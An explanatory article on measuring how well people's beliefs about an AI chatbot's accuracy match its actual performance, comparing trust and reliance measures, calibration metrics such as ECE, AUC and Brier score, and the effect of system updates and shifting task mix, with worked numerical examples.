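# Measuring how well people's beliefs about AI capability match its actual performance over time

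## What is compared when a belief about AI is called accurate

People's beliefs about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do partly determine whether they use it and whether they check its work. *User calibration* is how closely a person's beliefs about a system's accuracy match its actual accuracy. Automation researchers began studying user calibration in the 1980s, and the issue now arises daily for users of chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text.

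Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice she must give before moving out, and it says a month is enough. Whether she writes to her landlord at once or first checks the lease and local rules depends partly on how often she thinks the chatbot gets such questions right. Her estimate is 90%. A tester who put several hundred tenancy questions to the same chatbot and marked the replies against the law found 70% correct. The tenant's estimate is her *perceived accuracy*, and the tester's result is the system's *actual accuracy*. The *signed gap* is perceived accuracy minus actual accuracy, which here is 20 percentage points. It is positive because she overestimates the chatbot.

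Neither number means much unless its conditions are stated. The tester's figure holds for one version of the chatbot, in one *configuration* (the settings under which it runs, such as whether it can search the web), and for one *task mix* (the proportions of different kinds of question in the test). The tenant's figure needs the same details. If she was thinking of everything she asks the chatbot, including recipes, then nine in ten may be right, and comparing it with a score on tenancy law would wrongly count it as an error.

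Her belief about how well the chatbot usually answers also differs from her belief about the reply on the screen. She may think the chatbot usually answers well and still doubt this reply because it never mentions her lease. Studies collect both kinds of belief and calculate their accuracy differently.

### Trust, reliance and other things that resemble a belief about accuracy

Many studies that seem to be about perceived accuracy measure something else. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review on which much later work draws, separates what such studies might measure with a scheme from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior as far as circumstances allow. Perceived accuracy is a belief. Trust is an attitude, a person's sense that the system will help with a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person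 has something to lose. Reliance is a behavior, which with a chatbot means accepting an answer, checking it or rejecting it.

Circumstances can interrupt the sequence at any point. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on, or who find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people may also have to rely on a system they think little of. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, add that people may rely heavily on a system only because they want less work.

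Wischnewski and her coauthors also distinguish trust from reliance differently. In their account, people rely on objects but trust only what they ascribe intentions to, so they feel betrayed when trust fails but not when reliance does. The two overlap in practice because users often treat automated systems as if they were persons. Lee and See's distinction is easier to measure, because researchers can record attitudes with questionnaires and behavior with logs.

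People's confidence in their own ability is also separate from their beliefs about an AI's ability. *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems* (Lee and Moray, 1992) models an operator's choice between manual and automatic control as depending on both trust in the controller and the operator's confidence in running the system by hand. A housing lawyer and a first-time tenant could therefore agree exactly on how often a chatbot is right and still treat its answer differently. If the lawyer ignores the answer, that does not necessarily mean she underestimates the chatbot.

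Perceived usefulness is a central idea in the technology acceptance model, which Davis proposed in 1989 to explain why people adopt a technology. It is the degree to which people think that using the technology improves their own performance, so it is a belief about the person and the tool together. A chatbot that is right 60% of the time can be very useful to someone who spots the errors at a glance, while one that is right 95% of the time may save no time if the user has to check every answer fully.

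All five can differ within the tenant's single decision. She thinks the chatbot gets nine in ten such questions right, so her perceived accuracy is high. Her trust is low because a month's rent depends on the answer and she feels uneasy about leaving it to a machine. But the letter has to go tonight, so she relies on the chatbot fully and copies its answer in unchecked. She doubts that she would read the lease any better herself. She also finds the chatbot of little use for such questions, since a phone call to the landlord would have settled the matter. Researchers could classify her as a believer in the chatbot or a sceptic, depending on whether they saw only the letter or only her trust rating.

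So a measure of one of these cannot stand in for another. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires on the use of generative AI, argues that a high or low score on a trust scale cannot by itself establish good judgment, because a good judge's trust should depend on the evidence about the system. The units also differ, so nobody can meaningfully subtract four out of five on a trust scale from seven correct answers in ten.

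Relying on an AI well requires more than a correct belief about its average accuracy. Raees and Papangelis use the term "appropriate reliance" for the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. A tenant who knows that the chatbot is right seven times in ten, but follows every reply, has a calibrated belief about its record and still over-relies in three cases out of ten.

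### The user's calibration and the model's

In research on language models, "calibration" usually refers to a property of the model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the standard definition, under which a model is calibrated if the share of correct answers at each confidence level equals that level. This is *model calibration*, and it differs from accuracy. A model that attaches 70 percent confidence to every answer and gets 70 percent right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

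A model's confidence can mean the probability it computes for the words of its answer, a number stated in the text ("I am 80% sure"), or a signal such as hedging or declining to answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that these can disagree and that users see only the text. The tenant sees only an assured sentence, so she cannot tell whether the model's internal probability for "a month" was barely above that of the next candidate.

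*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "model confidence", the model's internal probability, from "human confidence", a person's estimate, from the text alone, of how likely the answer is to be correct. The paper's "calibration gap" compares how well human confidence and model confidence each track whether answers are correct. The term is easy to confuse with the signed gap, but it does not refer to a direct comparison between a belief and a score.

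Either kind of calibration can exist without the other. A model may have well-calibrated internal probabilities but phrase every answer with the same assurance, so its users learn nothing from those probabilities. A user who has checked a badly calibrated model's work for months may still know its accuracy to within a few percentage points. The two are linked, however, because stated confidence is one of the few cues a user has when deciding whether to trust an answer. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that users may trust faulty outputs or doubt accurate ones when a model's confidence is poorly calibrated, and that even well-calibrated confidence helps only people who believe it indicates accuracy.

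### Capability and performance

A belief about AI can be compared with a system's *capability*, which is what it can do at its best, or with its *performance*, which is what it does in a given use. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) cites a philosophical definition by which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". By this definition, one failure does not prove that the system lacks the capability, because the prompt may have been poor or the system may have lacked a tool it needed.

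Inferring how a system will perform in use from its capabilities is just as unreliable. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, defines capabilities as what a system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The same report describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on standard tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) proposes to narrow that gap by matching what a job demands to what a system can do, just as we can predict that a high jumper whose limit is two metres will fail at three. That prediction is easy because the jumper's ability and the height of the bar are measured on the same scale, but office work has no ready-made scale of this kind.

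Reliability further complicates the comparison. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools), describes an invented model that attempts ten tasks four times each. In one version, the model solves nine tasks on every attempt. In another, it solves each of the same nine on at least one attempt but none of them on all four. Both versions can solve the same tasks, but a user who gets only one attempt is more likely to see the second one fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats reliability and capability as separate dimensions.

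For the tenant, a belief should match performance, meaning how well the chatbot she has open answers questions like hers. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that evaluators should likewise test the deployed configuration, which includes the model's prompts, tools and workflow, rather than the model alone. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a claim about capability is really a claim about a test configuration if it doesn't say how the testers elicited that capability.

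Whether a belief about AI counts as wrong can depend on which system and conditions it is compared with. Suppose the tenant uses a free chatbot and correctly rates it at seven in ten. Her figure might look far too low if compared with the *frontier*, the most capable model publicly available at the time, running with every tool switched on. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) define calibration by the conditions that users encounter. In an experiment on AI readings of skin images, they scored people's judgments against both the system's overall accuracy and its accuracy on the cases each person had seen. Someone who happened to see an unusually large share of the system's errors has good reason for a low opinion of it, even if that opinion is wrong about the system overall.

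### Lee and See's account of a good match

*The More You Know* (Kraus, 2019) traces calibrated trust, meaning trust that corresponds to a system's capabilities and actual performance, to work by Muir in 1987. Ten years later, Parasuraman and Riley named two problems that arise without it, *misuse* (overreliance on automation) and *disuse* (neglect of automation that would have helped). Lee and See connected the two lines of work by arguing that misuse and disuse depend partly on how well trust fits what the automation can do, and that this fit can fail in three respects.

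In Lee and See's narrower sense, *calibration* is how closely a person's level of trust matches the system's capability. Trust above the system's capability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Lee and See draw the match as a diagonal line on a chart with capability along one axis and trust up the other. The chart requires a common scale, which trust ratings do not provide. This is a good reason to use perceived accuracy instead of trust when the aim is to measure a gap.

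*Resolution* is how far trust changes when capability changes. When resolution is poor, trust changes little across a wide range of capability. For example, a chatbot's accuracy on tenancy law might climb from 60 to 90 percent over two years while a user's estimate of it rises only from 74 to 76. A study that measured only at the midpoint, when both figures were 75, would find the user perfectly calibrated, even though the user's estimate had barely followed the change in accuracy. However, Wischnewski and her coauthors relay a warning that people whose trust shifts a great deal with a system's reliability may be overreacting.

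*Specificity* is the degree to which trust is tied to particular functions or moments. Functional specificity means that a person trusts each function of a system according to its quality. Temporal specificity means that trust responds to moment-to-moment changes, including changes in the situation, such as snow starting to fall on a road that a self-driving car was handling well. Both depend on a good *mental model*, the person's understanding of what the system does well and badly.

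Language models are uneven across tasks, and an update may improve one function while leaving another unchanged, so comparing only the overall level of believed and actual accuracy can hide errors. That level would be nearly all that mattered if a system never changed and people used it for one thing. Suppose someone believes a chatbot is right 80 percent of the time on everything, when it is right 95 percent of the time on summaries and 65 percent of the time on counting objects in pictures. On an even mix of the two tasks, the belief matches the chatbot's average accuracy. But the person would decide whether to rely on it for a particular task, and their estimate is 15 points too low for summaries and 15 points too high for counting. If their work then shifts toward pictures, they will overestimate its overall accuracy, although neither the belief nor the chatbot has changed.

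### What over- and underestimation cost

Lee and See describe pilots who trusted an autopilot and did not take over as it flew their Airbus A320 into a crash. They also describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In both cases people had stopped watching the system. Overestimation commonly causes harm this way, by removing the check that would have caught the error. The same thing happens with chatbots, on a smaller scale but far more often. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of chatbots presenting invented court decisions with complete confidence to readers who may be unable to tell they are fake.

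Underestimation of AI seldom makes the news. Lee and See describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit of using them. A tenant who wrongly thinks a chatbot is useless spends evenings working through leases or goes without an answer. Nobody files incident reports about these losses, so a tally of known harms will make overestimation look like the larger problem whether or not it is.

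The harm from either error depends on the stakes and on how hard the answer is to check. An overestimate of twenty points hardly matters for a film recommendation, but it could cost the tenant an extra month's rent. It does no harm to someone who would have checked the answer anyway.

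## How the gap between belief and performance is calculated

Suppose a system answers 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. It gets 45 of the easy ones right (90%) and 25 of the hard ones (50%), so its overall accuracy is 70%. Two people read every answer and estimate how likely it is to be correct, without being told which answers are correct. User A says 70% each time. User B says 95% for each easy question and 65% for each hard one. User A's estimates match the system's average accuracy but don't distinguish easy questions from hard ones, while User B overestimates the system on both kinds but recognizes that it does worse on the hard ones. Which user scores better depends on the measure.

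Every measure compares *p*, the probability the user states that an answer is right, with *y*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *N* is the number of answers.

### Five scores for the same beliefs

The signed gap needs only two averages:

signed gap = (average of *p*) − (average of *y*)

User A's average is 70%, so his signed gap is zero. User B's average is 80%, so her signed gap is +10 points. The sign matters because a person who overestimates a system needs different advice from one who underestimates it. But errors in opposite directions cancel out. A User C who wrongly expects the system to do better on hard questions might say 50% for the easy ones and 90% for the hard ones. User C's average is also 70%, so the signed gap is zero.

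The absolute gap is the size of the signed gap, regardless of direction. It is most useful for averaging over many people. If half of a group overestimates a system by 20 points and the other half underestimates it by 20, the mean signed gap is zero, which makes the group look well informed, but the mean absolute gap is 20 points. For a single person, the absolute gap is no better than the signed gap at detecting errors that cancel, so User C still gets a perfect score.

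Expected calibration error (ECE) does detect User C's mistake, because it makes the comparison separately for groups of answers that received similar probabilities:

ECE = sum over all groups of (*n* / *N*) × |average *p* in the group − share right in the group|

Here *n* is the number of answers in a group. Researchers often use ECE to check a model's own confidence, but it works equally well on a person's estimates. Steyvers and colleagues apply both ECE and the AUC measure described below to people as well as models. User A's 100 answers all fall in one group, where he estimates 70% and 70% are right, so his ECE is 0. User B is off by 5 points on the easy questions and 15 on the hard ones, and each group holds half the answers, so her ECE is 0.10. User C is off by 40 points on both, for an ECE of 0.40.

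User A gets a perfect ECE without knowing which answers are wrong, like the model that attaches 70% confidence to everything. The result also depends on how the analyst groups similar estimates, since real people give varied ones, such as 62%, 70% and 85%. If the groups are too wide, errors cancel out within them. Putting all of User C's answers into one group, for example, would lower the ECE from 0.40 to 0. Groups that are too narrow contain so few answers that chance alone can produce a large gap. If someone says 70% for ten answers, each of which really has a 70% chance of being right, their estimate will differ from the observed share by about 11 points on average.

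AUC measures discrimination, which is how well a user's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is short for "area under the curve", after a graph statisticians use to calculate it, but comparing pairs of answers gives the same result. Every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer scores 1 if the user gave the right answer the higher probability, 0 if the user gave it the lower one, and a half for a tie. AUC is the average of these scores.

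With 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, there are 2,100 pairs. User A ties on all of them, so his AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. User B's pairs divide as follows:

- In 1,125 pairs (45 × 25), the right answer is to an easy question and the wrong one to a hard question. She ranks these correctly.
- In 125 pairs (25 × 5), it is the other way round, and she ranks them wrongly.
- In the remaining 850 pairs, both questions are easy or both are hard, and she ties.

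Her AUC is (1,125 + 425) / 2,100, or about 0.74. User C's is about 0.26, well below chance.

AUC uses only the order of a person's estimates. Someone who said 2% for every easy question and 1% for every hard one would match User B's 0.74 despite enormously underestimating the system. User B's score also makes her judgment look a little better than it is. Her score comes entirely from knowing which questions are hard, and among the hard ones she can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. If a tester gave her only hard questions, her AUC would drop to 0.5 even if her beliefs stayed the same.

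The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, depends on both calibration and discrimination. It is the mean squared error of the stated probabilities, so lower is better:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

When User A says 70%, his squared error is 0.09 if the answer is right and 0.49 if it is wrong. His average over the 70 right and 30 wrong answers is 0.21. User B averages 0.0925 on the easy questions and 0.2725 on the hard ones, so her score is 0.1825, which is better than User A's even though her average error is larger.

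Splitting the score into parts shows why. A person who knows only the system's overall accuracy *a* and repeats it every time scores *a*(1 − *a*), which here is 0.21. User B sorts the answers into groups with different accuracy, which lowers her score by 0.04, but she overestimates the accuracy within those groups, which adds 0.0125. If she corrected her estimates to 90% and 50%, she would score 0.17.

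| Measure | User A (70% always) | User B (95% easy, 65% hard) | User C (50% easy, 90% hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gap | 0 | +10 points | 0 |
| Absolute gap | 0 | 10 points | 0 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.1825 | 0.33 |

A Brier score alone doesn't show whether someone overestimates a system, underestimates it or fails to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. It is also a poor way to compare users of different systems. Someone who gives every answer a 95% chance of being correct, for a system that is right 95% of the time, scores 0.0475, far better than User B, even though they can't pick out any of the system's errors.

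Uncertainty in the test result affects all five measures. If the 100 questions are a sample of what people ask, a result of 70 right gives the system's accuracy only to within about nine points either way. User B's 10-point gap is barely larger than that, and a five-point gap based on 100 marked answers could be due to sampling error alone.

### Getting people to state a probability

The easiest way to measure what people believe is to ask for one overall estimate, such as how many out of 100 tenancy questions a chatbot would answer correctly. A survey can ask thousands of people for this estimate. But researchers can calculate only the signed and absolute gaps from a single number, and respondents have to imagine the 100 questions themselves.

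Researchers can calculate all five measures if participants give a probability for each answer, like the "human confidence" that Steyvers and colleagues collect. In the skin-image experiment by Ventura and colleagues, participants moved a slider from 0 to 100 for each of 15 cases. Rating every answer takes longer, and it may change the beliefs being measured, since participants probably read more carefully than they would at home. The average of a person's ratings may also differ from the global figure they would have given, so researchers should report which one they used.

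People paid a flat fee have little reason to think hard about either number. Paying for accuracy helps, but the obvious payment rule rewards exaggeration. Suppose a researcher pays £1 minus the distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). Someone who believes an answer has a 70% chance of being right expects 58p for saying so and 70p for claiming to be certain. If the researcher instead subtracts the squared distance, as in the Brier score, the same person expects 79p for saying 70% and 70p for claiming to be certain. In general, if a person believes *q* and reports *p*, the expected penalty is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

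It assumes that people care only about their average winnings. Someone who dislikes risk may report a probability closer to 50% than they believe, because at 50% the payment is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Bets avoid this problem. The researcher offers a choice between winning £5 if the AI's answer is right and winning £5 if a wheel with a known chance of success comes up. If a person prefers the AI's answer to a 60% wheel but prefers an 80% wheel to the AI's answer, they believe the answer has between a 60% and an 80% chance of being right. The prize is the same on both sides, so their attitude to risk doesn't affect the choice. Bets take longer, though, because each belief takes several choices to pin down.

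Ventura and colleagues used a simpler incentive. They paid a £1.50 bonus to the 10% of participants who best estimated the system's accuracy. This rewards effort without pushing estimates up or down. But rewarding only the top estimates can encourage bold guesses over honest ones, because a cautious estimate close to everyone else's is unlikely to be in the top 10%.

### Why a trust score cannot be subtracted from an accuracy

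Much of the research on calibration has measured trust instead of accuracy. Wischnewski and colleagues searched more than 1,000 papers and found 96 about attempts to match people's trust to what an automated system could do. Sixteen used the same questionnaire, the Trust in Automation Scale. The rest used about a dozen other questionnaires, single questions written for the study, records of behavior and, in a few cases, brain activity or eye movements.

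To calculate a signed gap from a questionnaire, someone has to convert the score to a percentage, and the result depends on how they do it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked people who had used an AI to spot fake hotel reviews to rate four statements from 1 to 7. The average was 4.45 in the group that saw the AI's advice without explanations, and the AI was right on exactly half of the reviews they saw. Dividing 4.45 by 7 gives 64%, an overestimate of 14 percentage points. Treating the lowest possible answer as zero gives 58%, an overestimate of 8 points. Nothing in the questionnaire favors either conversion, and a rating in the middle of the scale doesn't necessarily mean that the person thinks the AI is right half the time.

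The content of the statements also makes the gap hard to calculate. One of the four was "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind", and no accuracy figure could show whether people who agree with that are overestimating the AI.

Ventura and colleagues calculated the gap by rescaling a 30-item trust questionnaire to run from 0 to 1 and comparing the scores with six measures of the system's performance. In four of the five experimental groups, the average score was statistically indistinguishable from the system's recall, the share of melanomas it caught. Only one group's score matched the system's accuracy on the cases its members had seen. Whether people appear well calibrated therefore depends on the performance measure chosen, and the researchers suspect that the matches are coincidence. The questionnaire also seems to have measured something more stable than a belief about performance,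 since the set of cases a person saw accounted for 6.8% of the variation in estimates of the system's accuracy but only 0.2% of the variation in questionnaire scores.

Participants in the experiment also rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy on three sliders, and the three ratings were strongly correlated (.87 to .93). When people rate trust case by case, their ratings may therefore reflect estimates of accuracy. But participants may also have given the same answer three times because the questions were similar and the sliders identical. Asking people directly to estimate accuracy is therefore safer than inferring it from their trust ratings.

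Most of the 96 papers compared groups instead of calculating the difference between belief and performance. The researchers set a system's reliability, for example at 60%, 70%, 80% or 90%, and counted trust as calibrated if people trusted the more reliable version more. Wischnewski and colleagues object that this only shows whether people rank the versions correctly. People who thought a 90% system was right 95% of the time and a 60% system was right 85% of the time would pass the test while overestimating both.

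Other papers correlated trust with reliability. This uses more of the data, but a correlation doesn't measure whether people's trust is too high or too low overall. If someone guesses that four systems are right 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, and they are actually right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, the correlation is perfect even though every guess is 20 percentage points too low.

Eighteen papers compared people's behavior with an ideal. In one, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could hand images over to an automated aid. Since the researchers knew how reliable the aid was and how they would reward speed and accuracy, they could calculate in advance how many images a person should hand over. Handing over 18 counted as too much trust, and 10 as too little. This method identifies overuse and underuse, so the review prefers it to comparisons between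 groups. But it suits only systems whose output people can accept or reject one piece at a time, and passengers in a self-driving car mostly accept or reject the whole system.

The review concludes that researchers cannot compare trust and capability directly, because the two lie on different scales and neither can be observed directly. None of the 96 papers reported a field study, so calibration was being tested under rather sheltered conditions. Only two papers dealt with medicine, because many of the health papers had tried to raise trust without regard to whether the system deserved it.

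### What behavior can and cannot reveal about belief

Instead of using questionnaires, researchers can watch what people do with an AI's answers. However, a person's confidence in an answer affects whether they rely on it only by being above or below a threshold. Suppose checking an answer costs £20 of somebody's time and always exposes an error, while a missed error costs £100. Accepting the answer unchecked makes sense when it is more than 80% likely to be right, because the expected loss from an error is then less than £20.

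User A thinks each answer has a 70% chance of being correct, so he checks all 100 and spends £2,000. User B accepts the 50 easy answers, five of which are wrong, and checks the 50 hard ones, for a total cost of £1,500. She overestimates accuracy by 5 points on the easy answers and 15 on the hard ones, but she makes the same choices as someone who knew both accuracy rates, because each of her estimates falls on the same side of the 80% threshold as the true rate. Her overestimate matters only when the threshold lies between her estimate and the true rate. If an uncaught error cost £250, the threshold would be 92%. She would still accept the easy answers because she believes they are 95% accurate, but their true accuracy is 90%, and her total cost would rise to £2,250, compared with User A's £2,000.

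People's behavior shows whether they take an AI's advice when they should. Doing so is weak evidence that their beliefs about the AI's capability are correct, so a researcher who wants to measure those beliefs has to ask people what they believe.

The simplest way to measure that is to count how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues point out that this gives credit for coincidence. A person who would have given the same answer anyway has not relied on the AI by agreeing with it. They therefore have participants decide, see the advice and decide again, and they count only the cases in which the first decision and the advice differ:

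relative AI reliance = (wrong first answers corrected after right advice) / (all wrong first answers that met right advice)

relative self-reliance = (right first answers kept despite wrong advice) / (all right first answers that met wrong advice)

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a person with perfect judgment would score 1 on each. The design has become standard. Raees and Papangelis found a multi-step procedure of this kind in 20 of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance they reviewed.

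In the hotel-review experiment, 199 people each judged 16 reviews. Without explanations, relative AI reliance (how often people switched to the AI's answer when it was right) was 30%, and relative self-reliance (how often they kept their own answer when the AI was wrong) was 72%. The two ratios have to be read together. People switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (28%) as when it was right (30%), so their high self-reliance looks like reluctance to change an answer, whereas Schemmer and colleagues take it as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. For a second group, the AI highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict. This group switched 39% of the time when the AI was right and 31% when it was wrong, so they distinguished right advice from wrong to some extent, though not much, and the statistical evidence for the rise from 30% to 39% was borderline.

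Both ratios also measure decisions by their outcomes. If an adviser is right nine times in ten and gives no hint of which answers are wrong, the best policy for anyone who does worse alone is to follow it every time, yet each resulting mistake counts as over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, trace a contradiction in the literature to this practice. Teams of people and AI often score below the AI alone, which suggests that the people should have followed it more, but researchers who examine the errors find that most came from following it.

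Their framework instead compares a person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information. The person's *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which they go with the AI. Suppose the tenant and her chatbot disagree on 40 yes-or-no questions, so one of them is right each time. Twenty questions concern general tenancy law, where the chatbot is right 16 times and she is right 4. The other twenty concern her own lease, where the chatbot is right 6 times and she is right 14.

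- The *rational baseline* is the better of always following the chatbot (22 right) and never following it (18 right), so it is 22.
- The *rational benchmark* is the score of someone who follows the chatbot on the law and herself on the lease, which is 30. That person's reliance level, 50%, is the appropriate one.
- The difference of 8 is the most that combining the two can add.

If the tenant follows the chatbot on 30 of the 40 questions, choosing 15 of each kind at random, she can expect to get 21 right. The best way to follow it on 30 questions is to follow it on all the legal ones and ten about the lease, which would get her 26 right. Guo and colleagues call the shortfall from 30 right answers to 26 *reliance loss*, the loss from relying on the chatbot too much or too little. The shortfall from 26 to 21 is *discrimination loss*, the loss from relying on it for the wrong questions. They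 divide each by the available gain of 8, which gives 0.50 and about 0.63. A tenant who followed the chatbot on exactly half the questions, chosen at random, would have no reliance loss but a discrimination loss of 1.25, and would get only 20 right, fewer than if she had followed it on every question.

This distinction changes the interpretation of some well-known experiments. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The experimenters suspected that the AI's explanations had failed to help because they led people to rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that people did rely on the AI more than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which recommendations to accept. Telling participants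 the AI's true accuracy would have corrected their belief about it without improving their decisions much.

In another dataset, on hotel reviews, the AI beat the participants so consistently that even an ideal decision-maker gained little by consulting the participants' judgments. In such a study, anything that makes people accept more of the AI's advice raises their scores, whether or not they have learned to tell good advice from bad. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* sets out how reliance and decision quality are related, and argues that the literature often conflates them.

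In a third reanalysis, asking people for a first answer, which the decide-twice design requires, altered the behavior that researchers wanted to measure. People predicted whether defendants would be rearrested, and some had to commit to a prediction before seeing the AI's. That group had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss than the group that saw the AI's prediction from the start.

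The framework covers only a choice between one's own answer and the AI's, and discrimination loss does not separate misjudging the AI from misjudging oneself. The ideal decision-maker's performance is also hard to compute when every question is unique, because a calculation fitted to the data can in effect look up whether the person or the AI was right and so overestimate that performance. Guo and colleagues used this calculation for their main results and report that a more cautious one led to the same conclusions.

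### A gap that updates during a conversation

The measures so far summarize a finished set of answers. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that computes the gap at every step of a conversation:

gap at time *t* = (estimate of the user's trust) − (estimate of the system's trustworthiness)

Both estimates run from 0 to 1. If the gap between them is within a set tolerance, the program classifies the user as well calibrated. If the gap is larger, the program reports over-trust or under-trust, depending on its direction, and displays a warning. The researchers set the tolerance at 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring. Fifteen people tried the chatbot, for a total of 144 steps.

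The subtraction makes sense only if a score of 0.7 means the same thing for trust and trustworthiness, but the two are measured very differently. The trustworthiness estimate starts at 0.925, the underlying model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. It then changes only when a hidden observer records that the chatbot has done something good or bad, and how serious it was. The trust estimate starts from a questionnaire with answers from 1 to 7, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. After that, it depends mainly on reliance, meaning whether the user accepts each reply, and slightly on the user's ratings.

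The starting values alone show that the scales don't match. The users' first trust estimates ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, so the program classed all 15 as under-trusting before they had typed anything. Yet they had averaged 5 out of 7 on the questions about their intention to trust the chatbot. A user would have needed to average above 6 on the whole questionnaire to start out as well calibrated, and even then, a set of attitudes would only have matched an exam score unrelated to the task. The researchers also did not reverse the scoring of the questions on privacy concerns and risk aversion, so more worried users received higher trust scores.

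Later readings also have a timing problem. In one legal session, the observer recorded a fault that lowered the trustworthiness estimate to 0.49, and the gap jumped to +0.38, the session's largest over-trust reading, before the user had seen the faulty reply. One step later, after the user had read it, their trust score dropped and the gap fell to +0.16. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the spike was caused by how the program updates.

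The tolerance has no clear meaning either. The program found a mismatch on 103 of the 144 steps. The researchers chose the strictest tolerance for legal work so that warnings would come soonest there, but legal sessions triggered the fewest warnings. Ding and colleagues say that nobody has independently established that the two estimates are comparable. They recommend starting from evidence about the specific task, or leaving the user's status undefined until there is enough evidence.

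A study could in principle track the gap in comparable units by asking the user for a probability at each step and marking each of the system's replies against a known answer. But the sessions averaged fewer than ten steps, which is too few to measure accuracy well. For a system that is right about 70% of the time, estimating accuracy to within seven points, roughly the tolerance in this study, takes about 165 marked answers.

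## Why a changing system makes the gap hard to track

Marking 165 of a chatbot's answers takes time, and the chatbot may change before the tester finishes. A study can't measure accuracy once and keep using the result, because the chatbot's version, its configuration and the mix of tasks can all change while researchers are still asking people what they believe.

### Splitting a change in the gap into its causes

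Suppose a paralegal uses an AI system for equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. The system gets 80% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones right, so its accuracy is 60%. She believes it is 70%, which makes her signed gap +10 points. The developer then releases an update that raises those rates to 95% and 65%. She notices some improvement and raises her estimate to 75%.

On her old mix of tasks, the updated system is right 80% of the time, and her gap is −5. But the system is now better at hard tasks, so she gives it more of them, until they make up 80% of the mix. Accuracy on the new mix is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 65 = 71%, and her gap is +4.

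| | Before the update | After, old mix | After, new mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on easy tasks | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy on hard tasks | 40% | 65% | 65% |
| Share of hard tasks | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Actual accuracy | 60% | 80% | 71% |
| Perceived accuracy | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Signed gap | +10 | −5 | +4 |

Between the first column and the last, the gap fell by 6 points. Three changes add up to that figure:

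- Her belief rose from 70% to 75%, which added 5 points to the gap.
- The system's capability improved, raising accuracy on the old mix from 60% to 80%, which took 20 points off.
- Her task mix shifted toward hard tasks, lowering accuracy from 80% to 71%, which added 9 points.

A researcher who saw only the gaps of +10 and then +4 might conclude that the user had come to know the system better. Yet if she had kept her original estimate of 70%, her gap would now be −1. She was right to think the system had improved, but revising her estimate made it less accurate for the work she now gives the system.

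The split between capability and task mix depends on which change the analyst applies first. If the mix had shifted before the update, accuracy would have fallen from 60% to 48% and then risen to 71%. That order gives +12 for task mix and −23 for capability, and the total is still −6. The two orders differ by 3 points because the update helped hard tasks more than easy ones. An analyst can report which order was used or average the two results, which gives −21.5 for capability and +10.5 for task mix.

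After the update, the +4 gap measures how much the paralegal overrates the answers she is getting now, so it is the one to use when deciding how much to check. The −5 gap holds the tasks constant, so it measures whether her belief has kept pace with the system. A researcher can easily make the mistake of comparing her current belief with the earlier version's test accuracy. That gap would be 75 − 60 = +15, which doesn't describe the situation before or after the update.

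The −5 also assumes that her 75% refers to the old mix. Asking her for a separate estimate for each kind of task avoids that assumption. Suppose she says 90% for easy tasks and 60% for hard ones. These average to 75% on the old mix and 66% on the new one, so she underestimates the system by 5 points on both and no longer appears to overestimate it by 4 on the new mix. A single overall estimate of 75% doesn't show whether she expects too much of the system or too little.

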